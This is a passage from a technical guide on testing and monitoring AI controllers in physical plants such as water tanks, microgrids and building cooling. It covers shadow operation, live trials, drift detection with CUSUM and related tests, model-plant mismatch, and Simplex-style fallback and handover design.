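The bench also adds its own delays. *Power Hardware-in-the-loop Interfacing via H∞ Model Matching* (2025) traces some of them to the conversion between digital and analogue signals, and reports measuring a delay before designing the interface. *Grid-Compliance Testing of Wind Turbines through Virtualized Component Tests* (2026) connects two sites by optical fibre instead of the internet because the link for grid signals can tolerate only a few hundred microseconds of delay. Such delays are negligible for a controller that acts every 5 minutes, but they could make a test of fast grid equipment unstable.

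In *Real-Time Co-Simulation for DC Microgrid Energy Management with Communication Delays*, Krishnan, Aftab and colleagues (2025) tested a controller for a small power grid with solar panels and batteries. A real-time simulator modeled the grid, and an emulated network connected it to the controller, which ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer. Every 5 minutes, the controller planned the next 24 hours of battery use. When the researchers raised network congestion to as much as 75%, the average delay for the lowest-priority messages rose from 24 to 57 milliseconds, and its variation grew 13-fold. The delay for the highest-priority messages stayed below 2.2 milliseconds.

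These measurements support giving control messages priority, but they barely test the controller's planning, because 57 milliseconds is about one five-thousandth of its 5-minute cycle. The researchers do not report how congestion affected costs or voltages, and they did not cut the link. The controller was also a conventional optimiser. Disconnecting the same controller for an hour while electricity prices changed would be a more demanding test.

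A small physical rig can also replace part of the simulated plant. The Hydra rig in *Detecting integrity attacks in IoT-based Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) has three tanks, a reservoir, two pumps and an industrial controller. A rig like this has real water and real sensor noise, but its small pumps and short pipes will not behave exactly like those in a town's water system.

Before testers connect the AI to live data, they should see the real devices switch to the fallback when the AI's commands stop, raise the right alarms and recover safely after a restart.

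### Watching without control

In shadow operation, the AI receives live data and calculates commands, but the existing controller keeps running the plant. Ali and colleagues have run their hotel-cooling policy this way on 104 units since 19 September 2026. They soon found that the fan in one type of unit was off in 23% of live readings, whereas the exported data they had prepared always showed it as on. The policy had never trained on that type of unit, and its valve commands swung between extremes. The team could not yet judge energy use because an energy meter was awaiting repair.

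Shadow operation can't show how the plant would have responded to the AI, because the AI's commands never reach it. Suppose the existing controller holds the tank within 5 cm of target while the AI runs in shadow on 15-minute-old readings. The AI's commands never differ from the normal inflow by more than 2.5 cm per step, and they all look sensible. If the AI took over with the same old readings, the growing swings described earlier would begin.

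Engineers can estimate what the AI's commands would have done only by using a model of the plant, so the earlier objection to simulation applies here too. Ali and colleagues accept this limit and conclude that replay and shadow tests can show that a policy is fit to take control, but that showing it performs better requires an active trial.

A shadow controller can also build up a fault that appears only when it takes over. Suppose the AI adds a tenth of the accumulated error to its command, and the existing controller holds the level 5 cm below the AI's target. The AI's command then grows by 0.5 cm at every step without affecting the level. After a day, the command would include an extra 1.44 m of inflow per step. Engineers should reset the accumulated error at the handover and check the first command before applying it.

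Shadow operation allows some safe fault injection. Testers can delay or cut the AI's copy of the telemetry while the existing controller keeps the original. This shows whether the AI's checks detect the fault in live data and how it behaves when the data return. Testers also have to confirm that the AI has no control. In Ali and colleagues' project, tests found that 78 of the 104 units reported being active while the software was still withholding their commands. The team found no command from the policy in the building's records.

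The AI is ready for a live trial once it has run for several weeks through ordinary data faults and engineers can explain the large differences between its outputs and the existing controller's.

### The first live commands

A live trial starts with equipment that the plant can do without and a narrow range of commands. For the tank, the operator might let the AI set the inflow only between 0.15 and 0.25 m per step, and return control to the fallback if the level moves 0.20 m from target. With steady demand, the level then changes by at most 0.05 m per step, so it takes at least 20 minutes to move from target to the handover point. If the level is rising, it is still 0.80 m below the overflow when the fallback takes over.

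A live trial is the first stage in which the AI's commands affect the real plant, so it can reveal mismatch that every model missed. It can also reveal faults in record-keeping. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a trial of home heating and cooling, found a risk that a controller that keeps learning in service will learn the wrong effect for a command if the network drops it but the software records it as carried out. The researchers recommend reading back the thermostat's setting to confirm the command was carried out before using that step for training.

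Ali and colleagues estimate that about four weeks of active control would be enough to measure a 10% energy saving, with an uncertainty of half its size. But a trial that long may contain no serious fault, and if the link works throughout, it will provide no evidence about outages. Testers therefore have to create mild faults, with staff present, and only in the AI's copy of the data. Operators' screens, alarms and protection devices should still receive the original readings. No operator should deliberately combine a 12-hour outage with a nearly empty tank, so evidence for such cases has to come from the earlier stages.

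The limits that make a live trial safe can also hide a fault. With inflow restricted to between 0.15 and 0.25 m, the 15-minute-old readings that normally make the tank overflow would cause a swing of only about 0.13 m either side of target, too small to reach the handover point. The operator should therefore widen the range gradually and treat any swing that persists as a failure, however small.

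## How is drift detected while the plant is running?

Pumps go on wearing out after a live trial ends, and by then no tester is injecting faults. Engineers have to find drift in the readings and commands of ordinary operation. They usually start from the residual at each step:

residual = measured level − (previous level + inflow − 0.20 m)

The inflow in the formula should be the command the pump actually applied, as *Adaptive Nonlinear Control with Online Identification and Receding-Horizon Optimization* (2026) specifies for a similar check. Otherwise, a lost command can produce the same residual as a faulty pump.

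In most of the earlier examples only the fault varied, but real demand varies all the time. Suppose it varies randomly around 0.20 m per step with a standard deviation of 0.02 m, independently at each step, and the level sensor is accurate. The residuals of a sound tank then scatter around zero with the same standard deviation. If the pump delivers only 90% of its command, they scatter around −0.02 m. A single reading is not enough to tell the two tanks apart, because about one in six of the sound tank's residuals is also below −0.02 m.

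### How large should a residual be?

The normalised innovation test compares the squared residual with the variance that engineers expect ("innovation" is the usual word for a residual in work on Kalman filters):

*e*² / *S*

Here *e* is the residual and *S* is its expected variance, which is 0.02² for the tank. The ratio averages 1 in a sound tank. A common limit is 9, which the ratio exceeds when the residual is more than three standard deviations from zero. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the ratio for a sound tank exceeds this limit about once every 370 steps, or 31 hours. With several sensors, the ratio becomes *e*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*e*, where *S* is the residuals' covariance matrix, which also describes how they vary together, and the limit comes from the chi-squared distribution.

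A three-sigma limit works well for large, sudden faults. The worn pump shifts the residual by only one standard deviation, so the limit takes about 44 steps, or 3 hours and 40 minutes, to detect it. Engineers can instead divide each squared residual by its variance, add up the results over 10 steps and compare the total with 18.3. The total exceeds 18.3 in about 54% of 10-step periods with the worn pump and in 5% with a sound tank, which amounts to a false alarm about every 17 hours. Squaring discards the sign, so the test doesn't use the fact that most of the worn pump's residuals are negative. It can, however, detect a sensor that has become noisier while its average error is still zero.

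The software has to increase the expected variance during an outage. After 12 steps without a reading, the predicted level has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √12, or about 0.07 m. If the software still uses 0.02 m, the first reading after the outage causes a false alarm in a sound tank about 39% of the time. With the right variance, that reading is more informative than usual. If the controller commanded 0.20 m throughout the hour, the worn pump leaves the level about 0.24 m below the prediction, or 3.5 standard deviations, which is enough to exceed the limit at once.

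### Adding up small errors

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, is better at finding a small error that persists. Divide each residual by its normal standard deviation to get *z*, and start two sums at zero:

upper sum = max(0, previous upper sum + *z* − *k*)

lower sum = max(0, previous lower sum − *z* − *k*)

The alarm sounds when either sum exceeds a threshold *h*. The allowance *k* pulls both sums back towards zero at every step, so ordinary noise seldom builds up. Common settings are *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

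Suppose the tank's residuals are −0.03, −0.01, −0.05 and +0.01 m. The lower sum rises to 1.0, stays there, rises to 3.0 and falls to 2.0. With the pump at 90%, the sum grows by about 0.5 per step on average, so it takes about 10 steps to reach 5. In the university lecture *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) explains why the allowance is half the shift that engineers want to find. Among CUSUM charts with the same average time between false alarms, the chart with this allowance detects that shift soonest.

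The table applies run lengths published by JMP, a maker of statistical software, to the tank at its normal inflow. A run length is the average number of steps before an alarm.

| Water delivered by the pump | Three-sigma limit | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of command (false alarm) | 370 steps (31 hours) | 465 steps (39 hours) |
| 97.5% | 281 steps (23 hours) | 139 steps (12 hours) |
| 95% | 155 steps (13 hours) | 38 steps (3 hours 10 minutes) |
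| 92.5% | 82 steps (7 hours) | 17 steps (1 hour 25 minutes) |
| 90% | 44 steps (3 hours 40 minutes) | 10.4 steps (52 minutes) |

CUSUM finds all four faults sooner and gives fewer false alarms. Engineers can speed up detection further after a repair or restart by starting the sums at half the threshold. According to SigmaXL, another statistical software company, this cuts the average delay for a one-sigma shift from 10.38 steps to 6.35, but false alarms come every 430 steps instead of every 465. Starting at half the threshold helps only if the fault is present when monitoring starts.

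A detection delay of 52 minutes or even 12 hours hardly matters for a pump that wears over months, but it does for a sudden fault during the morning peak. In the earlier example, a pump at 90% let the tank run dry about 31 minutes into the peak. If the fault starts just as the peak begins, the residual averages −0.03 m and CUSUM takes a mean of about 29 minutes to raise an alarm. In some runs it would take longer, and the tank would run dry before the alarm.

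That calculation assumes that the model predicts the morning peak. If it kept predicting demand of 0.20 m when customers drew 0.35 m, CUSUM would raise an alarm at the first step every morning. Sensor noise also breaks the assumption that residuals are independent. A reading that is too high makes its own residual too high and the next one too low, because the model uses that reading to make its next prediction. Before relying on the run lengths in the table, engineers should run the detector on old data from a healthy plant. A year of 5-minute readings should produce about 226 false alarms, and a much higher count would show that the residuals do not behave as assumed.

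### When 500 loops share a control room

One false alarm every 39 hours is tolerable for a single tank. With 500 such loops, the control room would get one about every 5 minutes, and operators would soon start ignoring the alarms.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms quickly but slows detection only gradually. By a standard approximation, a threshold of about 10.7 would cut false alarms across all 500 loops to a total of one a day. The 90% pump would then take about 22 steps to detect, or 1 hour and 50 minutes. Engineers can keep the lower threshold for the few loops where an hour's delay in detection matters.

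Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a test with a fixed false-alarm rate, if repeated indefinitely, will eventually give a false alarm even if the model never changes. A daily check with a 5% rate gives about 18 false alarms a year. Farran's alternative works like a gambler who starts with €1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. If nothing has changed, the chance that the money ever reaches €20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. The detector calculates this running total from the data and sounds the alarm when it reaches 20.

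With 500 loops, the expected number that ever give a false alarm is at most 25, whereas the ordinary CUSUM would produce 25 false alarms in about two hours. But the guarantee holds only if the healthy data keep the same distribution and are independent from step to step, so an unmodelled daily cycle would invalidate it.

Farran tested the method on 10,000 synthetic data streams, each with 2,500 samples before the change and 2,500 after. The method detected changes about as often as the best of seven existing detectors, but was much slower when the change affected only part of the input range. A comparable fault would be a pump that loses performance only at high speed. The method also ranks each new result against all earlier ones, so an undetected fault gradually becomes part of the comparison and gets harder to detect.

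Engineers have begun to use the same kind of running total for digital twins, which are models updated with live data to match a real system. *OpenTwin* (2026) applies it to a radio network. Although the detector checks the twin after every new measurement, it is designed to limit the share of healthy periods that end in an unnecessary resynchronisation.

### How fast are other recent detectors?

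*A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) reports a case study in additive manufacturing in which the detector raised an alarm at step 207 after a change was introduced at step 200. The detector then had to recalibrate itself for the updated model. One version gave no false alarms after the first change but took much longer to detect the second. According to the paper, there was too little data during operation to estimate the alarm limit accurately, so the actual false-alarm rate may differ from the nominal one.

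Using separate thresholds for different operating conditions can make drift detection faster and more reliable. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compared a single CUSUM threshold with one for each driving mode. The separate thresholds gave shorter detection delays at the same or lower false-alarm rates. The tank could use one threshold at night and another during the day, when demand is less predictable.

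A simple detector can outperform a more elaborate one. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) compared several monitors of a learned model on 700 normal and 5,250 altered sequences of robot movement. Prediction error alone had an AUC of 0.982, which is the chance that it ranks a random altered sequence above a random normal one. A monitor that took the largest of several signals had an AUC of 0.957. These scores measure how well the monitors separate complete sequences, not how soon they would raise an alarm during one.

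None of these three experiments used a working plant, and their detection delays cannot be compared because the faults differ in size. Before adopting any detector, an operator should compare its delay and false alarms with those of CUSUM on the plant's own data.

### Changed inputs, bad predictions and bad control

Some detectors make no predictions and check only whether the controller's inputs still resemble its training data. This suits a policy because it requires no separate model, but inputs can change without making a model less accurate. If operators raise the tank's target level by 0.5 m, every level reading may leave its usual range while the model stays exact and the residuals stay around zero.

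Accuracy can also fall while the inputs look normal. If the pump wears but integral action keeps the level on target, a detector that monitors only the level will not detect the wear, even though the residual averages −0.022 m. The review *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) treats a detected change as a reason to check the model, not as proof that the model is no longer good enough for its task. It also criticises detectors that need an operator to confirm that new data are normal before the limits can adjust, because a system that must keep making decisions may not be able to wait.

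Even a real loss of accuracy may not harm control. Control-performance indices directly measure how well the plant is being controlled. The best known, the Harris index, compares the variance of the controlled quantity with the lowest variance any controller could achieve, and a score of 1 is the best possible.

For the tank, the best controller would correct the whole deviation at each step, leaving only the latest demand noise. With the usual gain of 0.5, the variance is one-third higher, so the index is 0.75. With the worn pump, the index falls to about 0.70, and engineers would need almost four days of readings to be reasonably sure of the difference. The index also does not reflect the 4.4 cm drop in the average level, because variance measures only the scatter around the average.

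Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*, point out that the Harris index applies only to systems with one input, one output, no limits and unchanging behaviour. MPC controllers usually handle several quantities and work close to limits. Their alternative collects several features of performance, such as cost, settling time and the margin to a limit, into a list *z* and calculates

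*T*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

The averages *μ* and the covariance matrix *Σ*, which describes how the features vary together, come from a period when control was acceptable. A large *T*² means the current combination of features is unusual.

Suppose the features are the tank's daily water supply and its pumping electricity, which have a correlation of 0.9 in the healthy records. If both are one standard deviation above average on a given day, *T*² is about 1. If electricity is one standard deviation above average and the water supply is one below, *T*² is 20. Neither reading is unusual alone, but the pump is using too much electricity for the water it moves. Mallick and colleagues recommend including operating conditions among the features for this reason. If the pump was already worn when the healthy records were collected, its wear counts as normal.

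### Which part of the model is wrong?

A residual shows which prediction was wrong, but a large MPC model may predict each quantity from several commands. Looking for the command that correlates most strongly with the residual can mislead engineers, because one optimiser calculates all the commands and tends to move them together. If two pumps fill a tank and the controller always speeds them up at the same time, a fault in the first pump produces a residual that correlates with both pumps' speed commands.

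Badwe, Shah and colleagues, in *Model-Plant Mismatch Detection in MPC Applications using Partial Correlation Analysis*, presented a solution in 2008, and a journal version, *Detection of model-plant mismatch in MPC applications* (2009), followed. A partial correlation measures the link between two quantities after removing what other quantities explain. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a period in which the controller's setpoints changed enough.
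2. Estimate the part of each command that came from those setpoint changes rather than from disturbances.
3. From that part, remove whatever the other commands can explain.
4. Remove from the residual whatever those other commands can explain.
5. Correlate the two remainders. A clear correlation points to an error in the modelled effect of that command on that quantity.

In one simulation, the model had three commands and three controlled quantities, and it underestimated two effects of the first command by half. The ordinary correlations were misleading, because the first residual correlated more strongly with the third command (−0.88), whose modelled effects were right, than with the first (−0.63). The partial correlations were 0.38 and 0.40 for the two faulty effects and below 0.08 for all the others.

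The researchers then analysed 2,000 data points from a Suncor Energy unit in Alberta that removes sulphur from kerosene. Its MPC controller had performed poorly since late 2006. Using partial correlation, they identified faults in two of the modelled effects, including the effect of the reboiler's outlet temperature on a pressure valve. A separate team re-estimated the model from the same data and found the same two faults. It concluded that the model had the wrong signs, so it predicted changes in the wrong direction. The unit's operation had changed considerably in the two years since it entered service.

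This is good evidence, but it comes from only one real plant. Olivier and Craig also used partial correlation to look for wrong parameters, but in a simulation (*Model-plant mismatch detection and model update for a run-of-mine ore milling circuit*). A large partial correlation is more useful than a small one, because *Detection of Significant Model-Plant Mismatch Using Stepwise Method for Model-Based Control* shows that the mismatch can be serious even when the partial correlation is small.

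### Why a steady plant reveals little

Badwe and colleagues' first step matters most. They show that if the setpoints never change, the controller's rule determines the relation between residual and command regardless of the model-plant mismatch, so the data contain no information about the size of the mismatch.

Drift is a little easier to detect in the tank because random demand makes the controller vary the inflow by about 1.2 cm per step. With enough data, engineers can tell a weak pump from higher demand. They can do so sooner by adding a small random change to each command, a practice known as excitation. The table shows how long they would need to collect data before a 10% weakness in the pump equals twice the standard error of the estimate.

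| Random change added to each command | Time needed | Standard deviation of the level |
|---|---|---|
| None | Almost 4 days | 2.4 cm |
| 2 cm up or down | 20 hours | 3.2 cm |
| 5 cm up or down | 4 hours | 5.9 cm |

The larger movements save more than three and a half days but make the level more than twice as variable. The single test suggested earlier, doubling the command for one step, would change the level by 2.2 cm less with a worn pump than with extra demand. This difference is about the size of the noise, so testers would have to repeat the test several times.

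A test that shifts a water level by a few centimetres does almost no harm. In a refinery, the same kind of test can spoil product, and Badwe and colleagues warn that varying many commands for a long time means losing normal production. Mallick and colleagues note that re-estimating a model may even require operators to disconnect the system temporarily. Locating the error first reduces the disruption, because engineers then need to vary only the commands involved. They can also use changes that the plant makes anyway as tests. For example, many MPC systems have an upper layer that regularly recalculates setpoints for economic reasons.

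Operators should choose a time when the plant can tolerate the movements. The tank can easily spare 5 cm when its level is on target, but not just before a morning peak that it has barely enough water to meet.

### Is the fault in the data or the model?

Engineers also have to tell a bad sensor from a worn pump before they retrain the model. The table shows the tank's residuals for several faults, leaving out random demand. The controller predicts each level from the previous reading.

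| Condition | Residual | What gives the same average residual | What tells them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost data | None | Any other fault that starts during the outage is hidden | The first readings after the link returns |
| Reading frozen at target | Exactly zero | A sound tank | The missing noise, or a second level sensor |
| Reading frozen 4 cm below target | −2 cm at every step | **Pump wear or a leak** | The missing noise, or a second level sensor |
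| Sensor suddenly reads 5 cm low | −5 cm once, then zero | **A sudden loss of 5 cm of water** | A second level sensor |
| Sensor reads 2 cm lower at each step | −2 cm at every step | **A leak** | A second level sensor |
| Pump delivers 90% | About −2 cm at normal inflow | **A leak** | A change in the command, or a flow meter |
| Leak of 2 cm per step | −2 cm at every step | **Pump wear or higher demand** | A flow meter at the pump; customers' meters |

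Bold entries are pairs that the average residual cannot separate during steady operation. Varying the command separates pump wear from a leak, but not a leak from extra demand, because both remove water in the same way.

A sensor that suddenly reads 5 cm low is easy to miss because it produces only one large residual. The model then predicts from the biased reading, so its predictions match the sensor again, and the controller holds the true level 5 cm too high indefinitely. A reading frozen at target produces no CUSUM alarm, so the detector should also flag a residual that varies too little. Time-stamp and heartbeat checks, which need no model, should come first because they can rule out some data faults immediately.

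An extra measurement can help reveal an error, but one may not be enough to show which meter caused it. In the earlier example of a grid junction, three meter readings disagreed by 5 MW. Oracle's *Bad Data Detection*, a software manual, describes a standard test for such data. The test divides each residual by its expected error, squares the results and adds them up, then compares the total with a chi-squared limit. If each meter has an expected error of 1 MW, the total is 8.3 and the 5% limit is 3.84, so the data fail the test. But the estimator spread the disagreement evenly, so all three residuals are the same size and any of the meters could be at fault.

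When a grid has many meters, the pattern of residuals across them can suggest the cause of a mismatch. In *Detection of Topological Errors in Distribution Networks Using State Estimation Residual Patterns* (2026), Castin, Bahmanyar and colleagues studied smart-meter data from the local grid in Liège, Belgium. They divided each residual by its expected standard deviation and examined values above 3. A single high value among low ones usually pointed to a meter fault, while high values along a whole line suggested wrong connections in the grid model. In one case, two neighbouring meters had values of 5 and 6.9, which fell to 0.1 and 0.4 when the researchers moved part of the line to another circuit in the model.

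The diagnosis was less certain in another case. Three meters on one line had values of 3.8, 5.0 and 8.6, and one read 14 V lower than those before it. Leaving that meter out reduced the residuals, which suggested bad data. The residuals also fell when the meter was kept and part of the line was moved to a different circuit, which suggested a bad model. Castin and colleagues favoured the second explanation because the meter's voltage over time was unlike any other meter's on the line. They report no site inspection, which could have settled the question. Removing a reading that disagrees with the rest will normally reduce the residuals, so lower residuals are weak support for discarding it.

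The second stage of monitoring in *Adaptive Nonlinear Control with Online Identification and Receding-Horizon Optimization* applies a stricter test before changing a model. It checks whether the errors persist and follow a pattern over time, and whether the commands varied enough to be informative. It then tests whether an updated model predicts separate data better. In the tank, the separate data should include a period of different inflows.

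Grid operators face the same problem with state estimators. In 2021, staff from NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the American energy regulator, reviewed how control rooms assess the grid when data or tools fail. They held discussions with nine operators (FERC, 2021). In *Real-time Assessments*, a presentation on the review, Calhoun and Thiry (2021) asked operators, among other things, how they identify stale data and how they distinguish a data issue from a model issue.

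NERC's *Real-time Assessment Quality of Analysis* (2019) had already suggested ways to answer part of the second question. Operators can compare the power flow measured at both ends of a line, which should nearly match. A large difference suggests a problem with the data, and this check doesn't depend on the estimator's model. Operators can also track when each input last refreshed, separately from the estimator's mismatch and iteration count. If the inputs are fresh and agree with one another but the mismatch is high, the model is the more likely cause.

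The same guidance suggests mild warnings at two standard deviations and severe ones at three. Applied to 500 independent, normally distributed signals, these limits would produce about 23 false warnings at every check, one or two of them severe. The guidance allows for this by suggesting that engineers respond when a severe warning lasts longer than a set time. It also recommends monitoring several criteria and reviewing the limits periodically.

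The drift detector can fail too, as FirstEnergy's alarm software did in 2003. The grid standard reproduced in NERC's *Revisions to the Violation Risk Factors for Reliability Standards IRO-018-1 and TOP010-1* (2016) requires a monitor that alerts operators when the alarm software has failed. The standard's guidance is that the monitor should keep running if the alarm program stalls. For the tank, a tester can stop the drift detector during normal operation and time how long it takes anyone to notice.

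## What should the system do once a degraded condition is detected?

When a tank's level reading freezes, someone or something has to change the pump's command, because an alarm alone does not stop the pump from filling the tank. The AI can continue within tighter limits, a simpler and separately tested local fallback controller can take over, an operator can take control, or the plant can shut down. Each response depends on different parts of the system still working.

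| Response | What must still work | Where it suits the tank | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI continues within tighter limits | Readings of known age | Readings 15 minutes old, with the gain cut to 0.25 | A frozen reading still leads to an overflow, only later |
| Local fallback controller | Its own sensor, power and pump control | Frozen reading or lost link | It uses the same faulty sensor as the AI |
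| Operator | Alarm, second source of data, enough time | An unclear fault with hours to spare | The fault is too fast or affects too many sites |
| Shutdown | Pump control | Level near the brim | The tank runs dry |

A fixed rule can limit the AI's commands whatever the policy does, but it may only delay a failure. If engineers restrict the tank's inflow to between 0.15 and 0.25 m per step and the reading freezes at 0.2 m below target, the AI asks for 0.30 m, the pump delivers 0.25 m, and the tank overflows after two hours instead of one. In the home-heating trial in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, a fixed rule stopped both controllers from setting the thermostat below 17 °C, but such a rule can't keep a house warm if the boiler fails.

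The AI's uncertainty can also trigger a handover. The building controller in *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control* (2024) compares many possible plans and reverts to a conventional rule-based controller if its predictions for all of them are highly uncertain. This helps in unfamiliar conditions, but it may not catch a reading frozen at an ordinary value, because that reading can look normal.

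### Plants that cannot simply stop

Shutting down is safe only if it removes the hazard. As with lost messages, stopping is usually safe for a burner but not for the tank or for the cooling in a full server room. Power grids, and heating plants during a frost, have no safe shutdown because losing the supply is itself harmful.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) contrasts a car, which can stop somewhere safe, with a fixed-wing aircraft, which has to keep flying but can circle in a safe area. It calls such a collection of safe states a backup set. A plant that cannot stop also needs a backup set, meaning a way of running that the fallback can sustain until people have fixed the fault.

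For the tank, suppose the fallback is a pair of float switches wired directly to the pump. One starts the pump at its maximum rate of 0.30 m per step when the level falls to 0.5 m below target, and the other stops it at 0.5 m above. At normal demand, the level rises for 50 minutes, then falls for 25. This fallback doesn't account for electricity prices, but it needs no network or learned model.

### Switching while the fallback can still cope

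The Simplex architecture is a standard way to combine an AI controller with a fallback. A monitor checks each command from the AI and lets it through only if the fallback could still keep the plant within limits afterwards. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the fallback does not have to do everything the AI does. For a water tank, for example, float switches are enough if they keep the tank from running empty.

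The monitor needs the recoverable set, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as the states within limits from which the fallback can keep the plant in the set from then on. Some states within limits are not recoverable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall yet but cannot brake in time.

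The tank has states like this before the morning peak, which it must start with at least 0.50 m of water even if a sound pump runs at full power throughout. Before the peak, demand is 0.20 m and full power raises the level by 0.10 m per step. During the last five steps before the peak, the lowest recoverable level is therefore

0.50 m − 0.10 m × (steps until the peak)

Suppose the peak is three steps away and the tank holds 0.45 m of water. The lowest recoverable level is 0.20 m, so the tank is still recoverable. The AI proposes zero inflow to save electricity. That would leave 0.25 m with two steps to go, when the lowest recoverable level is 0.30 m, so the monitor blocks the command and hands over to the fallback. If the AI had proposed an inflow of 0.10 m, the tank would have held 0.35 m and the monitor would have allowed the command.

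An ordinary low-level alarm set at 0.20 m would not have sounded in time. After the step with no inflow, the level would still be above 0.20 m, but even with the pump at full power from then on, the tank would start the peak at 0.45 m and run dry five minutes before the peak ended.

A simpler monitor ignores the proposed command and switches whenever the worst possible command could make the state unrecoverable. Before the peak, the level can fall by 0.20 m in a step while the lowest recoverable level rises by 0.10 m. This monitor therefore switches whenever the margin is below 0.30 m. The margin in the example is 0.25 m, so the monitor would switch even if the AI proposed a harmless drop of 0.10 m.

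*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result that a plant stays safe if it starts in a recoverable state and the monitor follows a switching rule. The monitor must switch if the proposed command could break a limit during the next step or leave the plant in an unrecoverable state at the end of it.

The rule was tested on a simulated small power grid, where a solar unit's voltage had to stay within 3% of its target. A deliberately bad controller kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched away from this controller after an average of 127.4 steps. Without the switch, the voltage would have crossed the limit after an average of 130.2 steps. Each step lasted 3.2 milliseconds, so the monitor acted about 9 milliseconds before the limit would have been crossed, on average.

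A similar system has worked in service, with a human pilot in place of the AI. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, an automatic system detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

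### When the monitor has old data

The proof assumes the monitor has the plant's current state. Suppose the peak is again three steps away and the latest reading, now 10 minutes old, shows 0.45 m of water. If the AI has commanded zero inflow twice since then, the tank now holds 0.05 m and is already unrecoverable. A monitor that treats the reading as current would still allow an inflow of 0.10 m.

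The monitor can calculate the present level if it has the reading's age and the inflow since the reading. If it has only the age, it must assume the pump delivered nothing, which adds 0.20 m to the level it requires for every 5 minutes of age. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes an earlier design, Net-Simplex, whose recoverable region depends on the network delay. Net-Simplex works only if that delay has a known upper bound.

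Commands can also arrive late. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel, 2025) describes simulations of a safety filter, which corrects unsafe commands, on a system that acted on commands one step late. The filter's model did not include the delay. The system stayed within its limits when the filter predicted further ahead than the delay, so engineers would still need a rough estimate of the longest delay to expect.

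A frozen reading can become arbitrarily old. If the monitor uses the same frozen sensor as the AI, it calculates at every step that an inflow of 0.30 m would raise the level from 0.2 m below target to 0.1 m below. It therefore approves this inflow 12 times, and the tank overflows. The simplest protection is to give the monitor its own sensor. Testers should freeze the AI's reading and confirm that the monitor still switches.

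The AI's permission to act can also expire. In *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026), the monitor calculates how long the plant is certain to stay safe, and the fallback takes over when no more than one sampling interval remains. Outside the morning peak, a tank at target with normal demand needs at least 50 minutes to reach either limit, so the fallback would take over after 45 minutes without a new reading. A frozen value with a fresh time stamp would keep restarting this countdown, so the monitor would still need a second sensor or a check for unchanging values.

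The monitor and fallback should be close to the plant. In Damare and colleagues' experiment, the neural network ran on an off-campus computer and its commands arrived one step late, but a monitor inside the simulated grid checked them. The monitor and fallback also have to run at every step. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that an operating system crash can stop both of them along with the AI. Some designs avoid this by using separate hardware, according to *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018).

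A wrong model also invalidates the guarantee. If the pump delivers only 90% of its command, the tank needs 0.80 m at the start of the peak, and a monitor that requires 0.50 m will switch too late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reports a similar problem. A Simplex system that had been safe in simulation needed a different lookahead on a physical vehicle to allow for behaviour missing from the model.

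### Sixty minutes to overflow

If an operator has to correct the fault, detection, response and correction must together take less time than the plant takes to cross a limit. The table shows this time budget for the reading frozen at 0.2 m below target.

| Time since the reading froze | Event | True level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | Reading freezes | 0.20 m below target |
| 15 minutes | Alarm sounds | 0.10 m above target |
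| 35 minutes | Operator takes control | 0.50 m above target |
| 60 minutes | Tank overflows if nobody has acted | 1.00 m above target |

The operator has 25 minutes to correct the level. Stopping the pump would bring it back to target in about 13 minutes. If the remote stop command failed and the nearest technician was 40 minutes away, the tank would overflow.

The 20 minutes of response time may also be optimistic, because the operator has to notice the alarm and work out that the reading is wrong while the screen shows a level slightly below target. Someone who trusted the screen might add water. The operator needs another source for the level, such as a second sensor or a call to someone at the site.

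An alarm at 15 minutes requires four identical readings at the normal 5-minute interval. Waiting for six would leave the operator only 15 minutes to correct the level. If the controller also adds up past errors, as in the earlier example, overflow occurs within 35 minutes, and the operator has no time to correct the level even with the alarm at 15 minutes. The time budget should therefore be based on the fastest plausible failure.

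Combining responses gives more time. If the alarm at 15 minutes also limits the inflow to 0.25 m per step, the overflow happens at 105 minutes instead of 60. The fallback can then take over automatically if no operator acts by a set deadline. Calhoun and Thiry recommend something similar for grid control rooms that lose their usual analysis tools. Staff should agree in advance when to start the backup plan, for example after 10 or 15 minutes, and who does what.

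Some faults, such as the voltage collapse in Wyoming, leave no time for an operator at all, so the response has to be automatic.

### Returning control to the AI

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that in the original Simplex approach, the fallback never returns control once it has taken over. That is reasonable for a short mission, but a water utility would lose the benefit of its AI after the first communications failure. Returning control to the AI safely takes several steps.

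The controller should receive several new readings in a row, and an independent sensor should agree with them. Old messages released from a queue after an outage should not count as new readings.

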